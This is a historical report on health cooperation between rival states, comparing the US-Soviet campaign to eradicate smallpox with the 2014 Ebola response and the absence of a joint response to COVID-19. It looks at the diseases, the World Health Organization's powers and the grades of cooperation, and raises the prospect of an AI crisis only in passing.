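# Health cooperation between rival states: smallpox, Ebola, COVID-19 and the question of an AI crisis

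## Background: the diseases, the rivals and the World Health Organization

Rival states compete for security or influence and treat each other's gains as possible losses, though they need not be openly hostile. Health cooperation between them occurs when they act against the same disease. The best-known case is smallpox, which a World Health Organization (WHO) programme eradicated during the Cold War with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2014 China and Cuba took part in an international response, led by the United States, to an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2020 the United States and China both faced COVID-19 but mounted no common response.

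This contrast must come from the diseases, the state of relations at the time, the institutions available or what each government stood to gain. The character of the states does not explain it. The Soviet Union was at least as dangerous an opponent for the United States in the 1960s as China was in 2020, and the United States and China worked together in 2014 but failed to do so in 2020. A crisis caused by artificial intelligence would raise the same problem, since the United States and China would again be the two governments whose cooperation mattered most.

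### Smallpox, Ebola and COVID-19

Smallpox spread mainly through direct and fairly prolonged face-to-face contact and killed about three in ten patients, according to *About Smallpox*, a summary by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. WHO's *What is smallpox?* explains that patients became infectious only once the fever began, and that a rash broke out two or three days later, most heavily on the face, arms and legs. The rash made patients easy to identify, and by the time it appeared most were in bed, so they chiefly infected family and friends. A vaccine had existed since 1796 and could prevent illness even if given up to four days after exposure. A health team could therefore trace a patient's contacts after an outbreak had begun and still vaccinate them in time.

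Ebola spreads through direct contact with the blood or other body fluids of someone who is ill or has died from it, or with objects contaminated with those fluids. It kills about half of its patients on average, though WHO figures for past outbreaks range from 25 to 90 percent. People with Ebola do not transmit it before they have symptoms, so isolating the sick and tracing their contacts works very well, as the review *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2* notes. Early Ebola looks much like malaria or typhoid fever, so confirming a case takes a laboratory test. Ebola Communication Network's *Ebola virus disease* (2014) records that no licensed vaccine or specific treatment existed in April 2014. The epidemic that followed caused more cases and deaths than all other Ebola outbreaks combined, by the WHO's count.

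The COVID-19 virus travels in particles that people breathe out, which can hang in the air of a badly ventilated room. Infected people appear to be most infectious from about two days before they feel ill, according to WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), and people who never feel ill can also pass the virus on. In *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020) simulated an outbreak among 10,000 people with the demography of New York City. People without symptoms caused slightly more than half of all transmission in the model. Even when everyone with symptoms isolated immediately, the virus still reached more than a quarter of the population. Keeping that share below 1 percent also required finding and isolating at least a third of infected people without symptoms. The exact shares depend on data from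 the first months of the pandemic, but contact-tracing studies in Singapore and China also found that people passed on the virus before they fell ill.

COVID-19 was far less deadly for each person infected. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) used antibody surveys to include unrecorded infections, and gives a median death rate across countries of 0.466 percent in April 2020 and 0.314 percent by January 2021. The risk rose from about two deaths per 100,000 infections at age seven to about 20 percent at age ninety. These rates are based on everyone infected, whereas the smallpox and Ebola rates are based on people who fell ill, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, but COVID-19 would still be the least deadly of the three after any reasonable correction.

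| | Smallpox | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route of spread | Prolonged face-to-face contact | Body fluids of the sick and the dead | Breath, including through shared indoor air |
| Spread before symptoms | No | No | Yes |
| Deaths | About 30% of patients | About 50% of patients, with wide variation | Roughly 0.3–0.5% of infections (medians for 2020) |
| Vaccine when the response began | Yes | No | No |

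Rival states cooperated against smallpox and Ebola, whose carriers are usually visibly ill, but cooperation broke down over COVID-19, which many people carry while looking healthy. Whether a vaccine existed does not separate the cases this way, since the Ebola response began without one. Visibility may matter because an outside team can check a government's reports about a disease when the sick are easy to recognise. When many carriers look healthy, other countries depend much more on which tests the affected government runs and which results it releases. Three diseases are too few to establish this, and the governments' choices also differed.

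### Control, elimination and eradication

Control means reducing a disease, elimination means ending its spread in one country or region, and eradication means ending its spread permanently worldwide. The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox within its borders by 1936, but travellers kept bringing the virus in from countries where it still circulated. A country that has eliminated a disease must therefore keep guarding against it. Eradication lets every country stop, which is a large part of its appeal.

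Few diseases are candidates for eradication. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, lists three conditions: symptoms that health workers can recognise anywhere, a virus or other agent that infects only humans, and a vaccine or some other means of stopping it. Smallpox met all three. Ebola does not, because fruit bats are thought to be its natural hosts, and COVID-19 fails the condition on symptoms. The governments that responded to Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 could therefore aim to control the disease or end an outbreak in a particular region, but not to eradicate it. Eradication can fail even when a disease is suitable. Of seven campaigns to eradicate human diseases, only the one against smallpox has succeeded. The polio campaign, which began in 1988, has spent more than $18 billion and cut cases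 by 99.9 percent, but has not reached zero.

The choice between control and eradication also affects how much rivals need each other. A government can choose to fund control only in friendly countries, but eradication has to reach everyone, including the populations of hostile states and their allies, because one remaining outbreak can start others.

### What the WHO can and cannot do

The WHO is the United Nations' specialised agency for health. Its founding treaty, WHO's *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), came into force in April 1948 and opens membership to all states. The members govern it through the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting to which each sends up to three delegates. The Assembly sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. Each member has one vote, so Cuba's vote formally counts as much as that of the United States. Between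 meetings, an Executive Board of 34 people carries out the Assembly's decisions, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the daily work. The constitution forbids the staff to take instructions from any government and commits governments not to try to influence them. This rule matters a good deal when a citizen of one rival state directs a programme that the other supports.

The Assembly's legal powers are limited. It can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, but they bind only the states that accept them. It can also adopt regulations on certain technical subjects, including quarantine, and these bind every member that does not opt out within a set period. On any other health matter it can only make recommendations. In an emergency, the WHO may send aid only if the affected government requests or accepts it.

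The International Health Regulations, the most important rules for epidemics, bind 196 countries, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). They require each country to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks and to designate an office to communicate with the WHO. They also allow the WHO to declare a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm for an outbreak that threatens several countries, and to recommend measures to governments. An amended version took effect in September 2025. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, notes that the WHO still has no power of enforcement and its recommendations remain non-binding, but the United States rejected the amendments anyway.

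The WHO's remaining penalty is weak. The Assembly may suspend a member's voting rights and services if the member does not pay its dues, or "in other exceptional circumstances", but a great power can do without WHO services. It can also walk out, as the Soviet Union did in 1949 and as the United States later announced it would.

Larger states gain influence through their funding that the voting rules do not give them. Membership dues cover less than 20 percent of the budget, according to the WHO, and the rest comes from voluntary contributions, largely from member states. In 2022–2023 donors tied 87 percent of this voluntary money to specific programmes and deadlines, and gave the organisation full discretion over only 6.6 percent. In 2025 voluntary contributions still made up 83 percent of revenue, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. The members agreed in 2022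 to raise dues until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–2031 at the latest, according to the WHO. But the departure of the United States, the largest contributor, forced the organisation to cut its planned base budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and Health Policy Watch reports a gap of $553 million in the funds for emergency operations. The Assembly can therefore vote for a programme that then gets minimal funding and almost no staff, as happened with its first smallpox programme, from 1959 to 1966.

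### Three grades of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers different degrees of contact between governments. Two states act in parallel when they work on the same problem separately. They coordinate when they agree to divide the tasks, and they work jointly when their people belong to one programme or team.

The United States and China acted in parallel in 2016, when each signed a separate memorandum in support of a new African disease-control agency, according to *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* by Gayle Smith, who led the White House directorate for global health during the Ebola epidemic. Smith also describes a small piece of coordination from 2014, when American military personnel unloaded mobile laboratories from Chinese planes. The smallpox campaign offers a clear case of joint work. The United States and the Soviet Union, together with Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands,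 produced a single manual for making and testing the vaccine, according to CSIS.

Two states can cooperate at different grades in different activities at the same time, so a judgment of a whole case has to rest on its separate activities. During the Ebola epidemic, American and Chinese officers attended the same planning meetings but did not coordinate in the field, while experts from the two countries worked side by side in laboratories in Sierra Leone. Smith took part in the diplomacy and describes it from the American side, but the account is more credible because it admits the officers' lack of coordination, which counts against a close partnership.

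A higher grade is not always a better result. Parallel action can be enough if each government does its part. It requires little trust, because neither has to share information or rely on the other. Joint work can prevent gaps and duplication, but it gives each rival a closer view of the other's people and methods, and more ways to obstruct.

### The rivalries and the main dates

Between 1958 and 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence across the developing world while keeping nuclear weapons ready to use against each other. The period included the Cuban missile crisis and most of the Vietnam War, though relations improved for a time in the 1970s. Health aid was part of the competition, and the US government saw it as a way to win over newly independent countries.

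In 2014 the United States and China disagreed over Taiwan, trade, cybersecurity and human rights, but their officials still met frequently in high-level forums, as Smith recalls. By 2020 much of that contact had ended. Smith places the decline in cooperation before the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018, the year the two countries began a tariff war.

The United States had had no diplomatic relations with Cuba since 1961, and it maintained a trade embargo throughout the Ebola response. The two governments did not announce that they would restore ties until December 2014.

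Histories of smallpox date its eradication to either 1979 or 1980, because a commission of experts certified it in December 1979 and the World Health Assembly declared it the following year. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia in 1977, as WHO's *Smallpox* notes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | The WHO constitution comes into force |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union leaves the WHO |
| 1956 | The Soviet Union returns |
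| 1958 | The Assembly accepts a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox |
| 1967 | The intensified smallpox programme begins, with American money and staff |
| 1977 | Somalia has the last natural case of smallpox |
| 1980 | The Assembly declares smallpox eradicated |
| March 2014 | Ebola comes to light in Guinea |
| August 2014 | The WHO declares Ebola an international emergency |
| September 2014 | The United States announces the deployment of 3,000 troops to West Africa |
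| November 2014 | Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledge to work together against Ebola |
| Late 2019 | COVID-19 emerges in Wuhan, China |
| January 2020 | The WHO declares COVID-19 an international emergency |
| July 2020 | The United States gives notice that it will leave the WHO |
| September 2025 | The amended International Health Regulations take effect without the United States |

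## The Soviet proposal of 1958 and the delayed American support

The Soviet Union joined the WHO before the United States did, although it had refused to join any other specialised agency that the UN had set up, according to Time magazine. In February 1949, the governments of the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia resigned by telegram. Other states of the Soviet bloc also left. The three governments complained of unsatisfactory work against disease and of the expense, according to the newspaper report *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations* (1949). Brock Chisholm, the first Director-General, refused to accept the resignations and replied that it was too early to criticise an organisation that had been working for only a few months. The WHO constitution had no provision for leaving, so the WHO continued to count the absent states as members.

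*A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) and some other histories date the Soviet exit from the WHO to 1948, but press reports show that it happened in 1949. The return has no single date. A Soviet delegate announced it in July 1955, according to the newspaper report *World Health Organisation*, while CSIS gives 1956. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter of the WHO's official history, says the Soviets took an active part again only from 1957. Historians usually attribute the exit to the start of the Cold War, and the return to the political climate after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956. The Korean historian 노 (2024) notes that such accounts have not identified the real reasons for the exit. The usual explanation of the return is also doubtful, since the Soviet announcement came seven months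 before Khrushchev's speech.

### The polio vaccine as a precedent

When the Soviet Union returned, American and Soviet scientists were already working together on polio. American doctors had tested Jonas Salk's vaccine, an injection of killed virus, on about 1.3 million children in 1954. Albert Sabin of the University of Cincinnati had a rival oral vaccine of live but weakened virus. So many American children had received Salk's vaccine that Sabin had nobody left in the United States to test his own on. The Soviet Union had recurrent polio epidemics, which Stalin had denied, and no vaccine.

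The Science History Institute describes how Mikhail Chumakov, the head of a new polio institute in Moscow, visited Sabin's laboratory in early 1956 and invited him to the Soviet Union. Sabin went that June, after the FBI had interrogated him twice, and later asked the State Department for permission to send virus samples to the Soviets. The Defense Department warned that the Soviets could turn the samples into biological weapons, but the State Department approved the request.

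Chumakov gave the vaccine to 20,000 children in 1958 and found it safe, effective and easy to administer. In 1959 he extended the work to more than 15 million people. By the end of 1960 another 77 million Soviet children had taken the vaccine, as had 23 million people in Eastern Europe. The trials had no control groups, so it was hard to measure how many cases the vaccine had prevented. The WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann of Yale University to check the results, and she reported that the vaccine seemed to work but that definitive results were a long way off. At a conference in Washington, American scientists criticized the Soviet evidence more harshly. They were right about the missing controls, but the vaccine worked, and health services still use it.

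This was coordination, in which an American supplied the virus and the Soviets tested the vaccine, each providing something the other lacked. The US government only had to let people and samples travel. It did not have to fund or publicly endorse a Soviet programme.

### Zhdanov's proposal in Minneapolis

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO to eradicate smallpox worldwide at the World Health Assembly that opened in Minneapolis in May 1958. With his American hosts in mind, he began by quoting an 1806 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner, the inventor of the vaccine, that "future nations will know by history only that the loathsome small-pox has existed".

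The Soviet draft resolution set out a plan of about five years. Countries would produce vaccine and train vaccinators from 1958 to 1960, vaccinate the population in the main areas of infection in 1959 and 1960, and complete the work with further rounds in 1961 and 1962. In his accompanying report, Zhdanov was more cautious and allowed ten years. He recommended compulsory vaccination with freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot climates without reliable refrigeration. He also suggested the "Leicester system", an English method of finding and isolating cases quickly, which the draft resolution did not mention. This system resembled surveillance and containment, the method that later proved so important.

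Chisholm had already proposed a global campaign in 1953, at about $131,000 a year, but the American and British delegates were among those who rejected it. CSIS attributes the better reception in 1958 to the delegates' eagerness to welcome the Soviets back. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, consider this explanation too simple. They found that the Soviets had sent a first draft to WHO staff in March, and that delegates, mindful of the large outbreaks of 1957 and 1958, discussed the plan on its merits. Australia and Switzerland worried about the resources required. The Assembly then asked the Director-General to study the costs and practical problems before committing itself.

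Manela and CSIS both describe the Soviet vaccine offer as 25 million doses a year. The WHO's accounts, reproduced by Fenner and colleagues, list a single gift of 25 million doses in 1958 and no further Soviet donation to the WHO before 1967. The pledge of 25 million doses a year dates from 1966. But in the meantime the Soviets were giving far more vaccine directly to other governments, including roughly 100 million doses a year to India.

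The most practical Soviet motive was to stop imported cases of smallpox. Fenner and colleagues count 537 between 1950 and 1957, mostly brought into the Central Asian republics from Afghanistan and Iran. That is about 67 a year, fewer than the "hundreds" that later accounts mention, but enough to force the Soviet Union to keep vaccinating its whole population. Prestige was another motive, because the government had treated the end of smallpox at home as proof of what the revolution had achieved. The proposal was also a response to the campaign against malaria, which the WHO had begun in 1955 with heavy American funding and no Soviet role. Manela considers the Soviets largely justified in seeing that campaign as a bid for American influence in the developing world. Apart from these reasons of state, Zhdanov had his own interest in the proposal, which he initiated. He had been studying since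 the early 1950s which diseases the Soviet Union could eliminate.

### Why the United States held back

The American delegates said conspicuously little about the proposal in 1958 and in 1959, when the Assembly unanimously adopted eradication as a goal. They did not oppose the plan but offered no money for it. US officials thought that if the Soviets wanted to show enthusiasm for international health, they could join the malaria campaign. Manela found that a government briefing paper for Khrushchev's September 1959 visit to the United States recommended much the same position.

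The Director-General had estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected countries would cost $97.7 million, most of which those countries would have to pay themselves. The WHO's smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640. None of the delegates who voted for the programme mentioned this gap. Manela puts the annual budget before 1967 at $100,000 to $200,000, but the detailed accounts show spending as low as $76,000 in 1961.

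One doctor and a secretary ran the smallpox programme in Geneva, while the malaria division had 28 professional staff at headquarters. When the doctor left in 1963, a colleague took over the smallpox work part-time. The WHO never had more than five full-time smallpox advisers in the field before 1966. A Soviet delegate complained in 1965 that malaria had been the WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox its "foster child".

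Smallpox was declining nonetheless. Fenner and colleagues estimate that it was endemic (continuously circulating) in 59 countries and territories in 1959 and in 31 by early 1967. Pakistan and India launched national campaigns in 1961 and 1962, and China ended transmission at about the same time, although the WHO could not confirm this until 1978. Bhattacharya and Campani cite such work to argue that histories centred on the United States wrongly treat the years before 1967 as wasted. The fall in the number of endemic countries supports their argument, but more than a billion people lived in the countries that still had smallpox in 1967.

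### The American reversal

The malaria campaign, which relied on killing mosquitoes with DDT, was in trouble by the early 1960s. The more DDT the teams sprayed, the more resistant mosquitoes they found. Smallpox, by contrast, spreads without insects. When James Watt of the US Public Health Service asked colleagues in 1962 which disease the country should try to eradicate, several chose smallpox. One thought eradicating smallpox was "almost certainly" possible and eradicating malaria only "perhaps" possible. Another argued that the profession needed to prove just once that it could eradicate a disease.

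American delegates began to change their position before the president did. In 1963 one of them argued that the WHO should pay for smallpox eradication from its regular budget, and in 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and four other countries jointly sponsored a resolution asking for a proper plan. Engineers had developed a pedal-powered jet injector that could vaccinate up to 1,000 people an hour. In a trial in Brazil in 1965, it cut the cost of a vaccination campaign to a third.

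President Lyndon Johnson's staff were concerned that the escalating war in Vietnam was damaging the country's reputation in the developing world. The United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and fighting smallpox offered a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill. The WHO had also chosen smallpox as the theme of World Health Day on 7 April. Manela writes that the White House marked the day with a statement supporting eradication, while Fenner and colleagues say that officials proposed such a statement but never issued it. Manela's version is more likely because he cites White House memoranda from that March. On 18 May, during the World Health Assembly, Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975, but he promised no particular sum. The American delegates at the same Assembly opposed a special WHO budget for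 smallpox, because US policy was that the WHO should give technical advice and leave supplies to other donors.

The first large American commitment grew out of a measles programme. The United States had been paying for measles vaccination in West Africa, and in 1965 the aid agency USAID asked the CDC for technical help. Donald Henderson, a CDC epidemiologist who later ran the global smallpox campaign, and his colleagues doubted that the African governments could afford to continue measles vaccination once the aid stopped, whereas eradicating smallpox could bring a permanent gain. They proposed combining the two, and in November the White House announced plans to protect 105 million people in 18 countries. Fenner and colleagues call the decision a reluctantly accepted by-product of the measles campaign. Johnson made the pledge because he needed a gesture, but the measles programme better explains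 how the pledge acquired money and staff.

### The budget fight of 1966

Marcolino Candau, the Brazilian who had succeeded Chisholm as Director-General in 1953, doubted that eradication was possible. WHO staff then believed that it required vaccinating at least 80 percent of the population, and he knew from working in Brazil that nobody could do this in the Amazon. He also feared that another failure after malaria would ruin the WHO's credibility. After Johnson's pledge, senior WHO officials insisted that the United States send Henderson to lead the programme. They reasoned that if the Americans wanted eradication, they should take responsibility for it.

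Candau asked the 1966 Assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox, as a separate item that members could reject without losing the rest of the budget. The request helped push the total budget up by about 16 percent. When the rich countries objected, he offered to cut the smallpox money, which Manela takes as a sign that the programme was not a priority for the organisation. The Assembly voted on three proposals, each needing a two-thirds majority.

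| Proposal | Money for smallpox | Votes for | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, supported by the Soviet Union | About $1 million | 18 | 56 |
| United States | About $1.4 million | 36 | 60 |
| Director-General | $2.4 million | 60 | 58 |

Neither superpower supported the full amount. It passed by two votes, mainly with support from developing countries, and the West and Central African governments that the United States had promised to help were especially keen. According to the Science History Institute, the State Department had told the American delegates to support a smallpox budget without openly supporting eradication, to avoid appearing to cooperate with the Soviets. That instruction is hard to reconcile with Johnson's public pledge a year earlier, though it would fit the department's long-standing dislike of the idea.

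The participants later disagreed about Candau. Henderson remembered him working behind the scenes to derail the programme. Bhattacharya and Campani point out that Isao Arita, the Japanese doctor who ran the small smallpox office in Geneva, remembered Candau defending eradication before the Executive Board in January 1966. Both memories may be accurate. Candau presented the funding request to the Assembly, but after the vote he told his regional directors privately that he doubted eradication was feasible. That July his senior staff cut the smallpox office's travel budget from $6,400 to $2,400, and restored it only after Henderson threatened not to take the job.

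### Reasons for different audiences

Johnson presented international cooperation to the world as a way past the Cold War. He called for a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature", in which the two sides could work together despite their conflict. Officials defending health aid at home used nearly the opposite argument. "The best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty," one of them said in an address that Manela found in the files of a Johnson aide. The speaker expressly left humanity and brotherhood aside and appealed to American self-interest. The address shows how an anti-communist could support a programme that the Soviet Union had proposed, but it is undated and concerns health aid in general, so it does not prove why the administration chose smallpox.

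The two arguments could coexist because the programme belonged to the WHO. Neither government had to give the other the credit, and each could tell its own public that the work served the national cause. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had already said in 1957 that working through the UN earned the United States credit for altruism instead of power politics.

### Does the delay count against shared danger?

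Shared danger was not enough to bring American support in 1958. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year worldwide, and American health services were still paying for routine vaccination against it, but Johnson did not pledge support until seven years later. The danger had not grown much in the meantime. Governments reported about 61,000 cases in 1960 and just under 50,000 in 1964, though most cases went unreported. Air travel had made imported cases more worrying, and Europe had 13 imported outbreaks in the first months of 1962, but the United States had not had an outbreak since 1947.

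One can reply that the two countries never shared the danger equally. The Soviet Union had long borders with countries where smallpox was endemic, and the United States had none. This explains the American indifference of 1958 fairly well, but it makes the support of 1965 harder to explain, because the geography had not changed. But by then the malaria campaign was failing, the White House wanted to repair its reputation, and there was an aid programme to which smallpox could be added.

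The delay is therefore evidence against the claim that shared danger is enough to make rivals cooperate. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that a common danger gives rivals something to cooperate on once each has its own reason to do so. Rivalry made American officials cool towards the Soviet idea in 1958, but later made them eager for a display of goodwill. They could take so long because smallpox was an old and fairly stable threat, and the Soviet proposal was as useful in 1965 as it had been in 1958. In an epidemic that peaks within months, an offer of help loses most of its value if the other government takes years to accept it.

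## How Americans and Soviets ran one smallpox campaign, 1967 to 1980

By the end of 1966 the smallpox campaign had a budget, but it still depended on Soviet vaccine, and the Soviet government objected to the American in charge, Donald Henderson. According to Manela, Moscow argued that the programme had been a Soviet initiative and that a Russian should lead it. Henderson's position was unusual because WHO rules forbade him to take instructions from any government, yet the United States paid his salary for all eleven of his years in Geneva.

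At the World Health Assembly of May 1967, Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, whether the vaccine donations would continue. Venediktov replied that the Soviets had checked him out and now believed he was an honest man and a good scientist who wanted only to eradicate smallpox. "You will have our full support," he said. He could not officially promise vaccine for more than a year at a time, but he explained that once a planned economy has a production quota, it usually meets it. This account comes from an article Henderson published in 1998, so it may be embellished. But the Soviets did keep sending vaccine and supplied most of what the campaign used.

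### A small office with two powerful backers

Henderson's unit had only ten people for most of the campaign, four of them secretaries. Fenner and colleagues report in *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the WHO's official history, that the unit had to guide work in more than 50 countries but could not compel any of them to start a programme, follow a plan or pay for one. Its letters had to go through the WHO's regional offices, and a reply could take months. Staff got round this by sending copies directly. They dealt with a vaccine shortage in Uganda within days, at a time when a telex took eight or nine weeks by the official route.

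The two superpowers supplied some of the authority that the unit lacked. Before each Assembly, Henderson met the American and Soviet delegations and relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda, which allowed him to shame countries that were making little progress. He also asked American and Soviet diplomats in the affected countries to press health officials who were not cooperating, including some in the WHO's regional offices. Governments in the developing world could often play one superpower off against the other, but this was much harder when both embassies asked for the same thing.

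The unit also divided the laboratory work between the two countries. Field staff sent specimens from suspected patients to Geneva, and once a week the unit flew them on, alternating between the CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations. This was meant to avoid overloading either laboratory, but it also made each superpower rely on the other for a large share of the diagnoses. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, the Russian scientist Lev Sandakhchiev recalls that each side strongly suspected at the time that the other might abuse such research. The American suspicion was justified, because the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

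Soviet citizens also worked in the programme. When the Soviet government wanted more of them hired, Henderson went to Moscow to help review the candidates, according to CSIS. In 1976 Ivan Ladnyi, a former WHO smallpox adviser in Nairobi, became the assistant director-general responsible for the programme, so the American in charge had a Soviet superior for the last part of the campaign.

American and Soviet direct aid to governments was less closely connected. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history, reports that the United States provided almost all outside help in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent vaccine to several Asian countries and some African ones. The campaign therefore included all three grades of cooperation.

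| Activity | How the two countries shared it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Manual for vaccine producers | Specialists from both countries wrote it together | Joint work |
| WHO staff | Americans and Soviets served in one programme | Joint work |
| Testing of specimens | Atlanta and Moscow took alternate shipments | Coordination |
| Pressure on governments | Diplomats of both countries acted at Henderson's request | Coordination |
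| Direct aid | Each country mostly helped its own set of governments | Mainly parallel action |

### The substandard Soviet vaccine

Smallpox vaccine contained live virus, and a batch that had lost too much of it could fail to protect people. Laboratories measured the vaccine's strength by putting diluted vaccine on the membranes of chick embryos and counting the spots, or pocks, that the virus produced. The WHO required at least 100 million pock-forming units per millilitre, even after four weeks at 37 °C, because most of the vaccine would go to the tropics.

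Few producers met this standard when the campaign began, as Fenner and colleagues show in *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*. In February 1967 the Geneva unit sent questionnaires to 77 laboratories. Of the 59 that replied, 31 reported that their last three batches were all strong enough when new, and only 16 reported that all the batches they had tested withstood heat. When a Dutch institute at Bilthoven tested 35 batches meant for the campaign, 22 failed. The unit concluded that at most a tenth of the vaccine in use in the affected countries was good enough.

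Until then the WHO had tested only the vaccine that governments donated to it. Its staff considered gifts between governments a matter for those governments alone. Most Soviet vaccine went directly to countries such as India and Afghanistan, so the WHO had never tested it. After 1968 the unit asked all producers supplying the eradication programmes to submit samples regularly, and laboratories in Bilthoven and Toronto tested them. Some of the Soviet batches tested before 1971 did not meet the standard.

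It is not clear how serious the problem was, because Fenner and colleagues write of "a few batches" without giving a number, and their published totals combine Soviet results with those of other European producers. Henderson and Ladnyi both co-wrote the account, and neither had much reason to dwell on the subject.

Henderson dealt with the problem in private. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, which Manela found in the WHO archive, he described relations with the Soviets as "most satisfactory". He wrote that time and persistence would resolve any issues "quietly and effectively", and that colleagues should not discuss them openly. He had good reason to be careful, because the Soviet Union renewed its pledge only from year to year and no other country could produce vaccine on the same scale. The stock in Geneva was so small that the unit could often send a country only enough for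 two or three months. A public complaint would also have embarrassed the Soviet government, which had joined the campaign partly for prestige.

The unit had already begun to set common rules for all producers. In March 1968 specialists from Moscow, Philadelphia, Toronto, Bilthoven and Prague met in Geneva to compare their methods. They then inspected the Moscow institute and Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia, two of the largest suppliers, and examined their production data. Commercial secrecy was a greater obstacle here than the Cold War, since the Lister Institute in Britain, which led the field in freeze-dried vaccine, refused to let the group visit because it feared for its trade secrets.

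Agreed methods mattered because two honest laboratories could get different results from the same vaccine. For example, using eggs incubated for eleven days instead of twelve made a vaccine seem only about a third as strong. When a producer's result differed from Bilthoven's, the unit had the test repeated and could supply a reference vaccine of known strength. This meant that a dispute about Soviet honesty could be handled as a question of laboratory technique.

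Soviet vaccine regularly met the standard after an intensive review of procedures. Swiss vaccine went through the same process in 1972, and some American batches made for jet injectors had also been too weak. The Soviets could therefore see that the rules did not single them out, but they still had to take seriously the findings of laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada, both NATO members.

Henderson kept the dispute private, which carried a risk for the countries that used the vaccine. A health ministry that did not know about a weak batch could not revaccinate the people who had received it. Henderson did not relax the testing, however. The WHO checked donated vaccine in advance until a producer's samples consistently met the standard, and even then it tested samples after delivery.

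### Why surveillance and containment replaced mass vaccination

The campaign began by having national teams vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population while health services reported cases, investigated them and contained each outbreak. Planners chose the 80 percent target because they thought a well-run programme could reach it, not because it had an epidemiological basis.

Even a successful mass campaign could leave enough people unprotected for smallpox to keep spreading. In a crowded district of a million people, 80 percent coverage leaves 200,000 unvaccinated, and every birth adds another. Vaccinators also tended to miss the same people each time, such as migrants and families in remote villages.

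Surveillance and containment relied on smallpox spreading slowly, with 10 to 14 days between one generation of cases and the next. A team that found an outbreak quickly could isolate the patients and vaccinate the people around them before the virus spread further. This could work even if many people elsewhere in the district were unvaccinated, provided that no infected person reached them. CDC staff worked out much of the method in West and Central Africa, although Zhdanov had recommended something similar in 1958.

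The method depended on finding unreported cases. From 1971, searchers carried a card with a photograph of a smallpox patient and asked villagers and schoolchildren whether they had seen anyone with a similar rash, as plates in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* show. In Indonesia, posters offered 5,000 rupiahs to the first person who reported a real case.

A new instrument, the bifurcated needle, made vaccination easier. Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories had invented it as a small fork that holds a drop of vaccine between its prongs. The vaccinator pricked the skin 15 times, which even an illiterate worker could quickly learn to do. Ladnyi helped organise the field studies that preceded the needle's general use, and Wyeth waived its royalties on needles made for the WHO. The needle used only a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine, so this American invention made the Soviet supply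 go up to four times as far.

Manela writes that the programme moved quickly to the new strategy of surveillance and containment, but Fenner and colleagues describe a much slower change. Public health officials were used to mass vaccination, and many had never checked whether their vaccine worked. Most areas took a long time to adopt the new strategy, and some African countries never fully did. Fenner and colleagues are more convincing, because some of them ran the programme and admit that their own training efforts fell short.

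The strategy also suffered when governments concealed outbreaks. Iran did so from 1970 to 1972, Iraq from 1971 to 1972 and Somalia in 1976, according to Fenner and colleagues. Smallpox causes a conspicuous rash, but outsiders could use it to identify cases only if they could get near the patients. In 1972 smallpox spread through Iran, Iraq and Syria and reached Yugoslavia, which did not have enough freeze-dried vaccine. The Geneva unit sent Yugoslavia its entire reserve of half a million doses.

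### The wars and the last cases

The campaign had to operate during several wars. Manela credits its staff with negotiating with governments and armed groups for access to conflict zones. But Fenner and colleagues record that civil war seriously disrupted operations in Nigeria, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Uganda.

Despite Nigeria's civil war from 1967 to 1970, the American-backed programme in western and central Africa eliminated smallpox from 20 countries by 1970, according to CSIS. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history, records that by the end of 1971 the disease had also disappeared from all but three countries in eastern and southern Africa.

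In 1971 the war that separated Bangladesh from Pakistan disrupted the campaign in one of the most densely populated parts of the world. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, later moved American staff and money to the campaign there. He reasoned that his duty to protect Americans' health included fighting smallpox in Bangladesh, and few people in Washington asked questions. In 1975 Rahima Banu, a three-year-old girl on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, had the last natural case of variola major, the deadlier form of smallpox.

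The milder form survived in the Horn of Africa. Henderson told VOA (2009), the US government's international broadcaster, that for a long period after a Marxist takeover in Ethiopia, smallpox workers were the only people allowed to leave the capital. Kidnappings, floods and the movements of nomads also hampered the campaign. The last person known to have caught smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old cook in neighbouring Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977.

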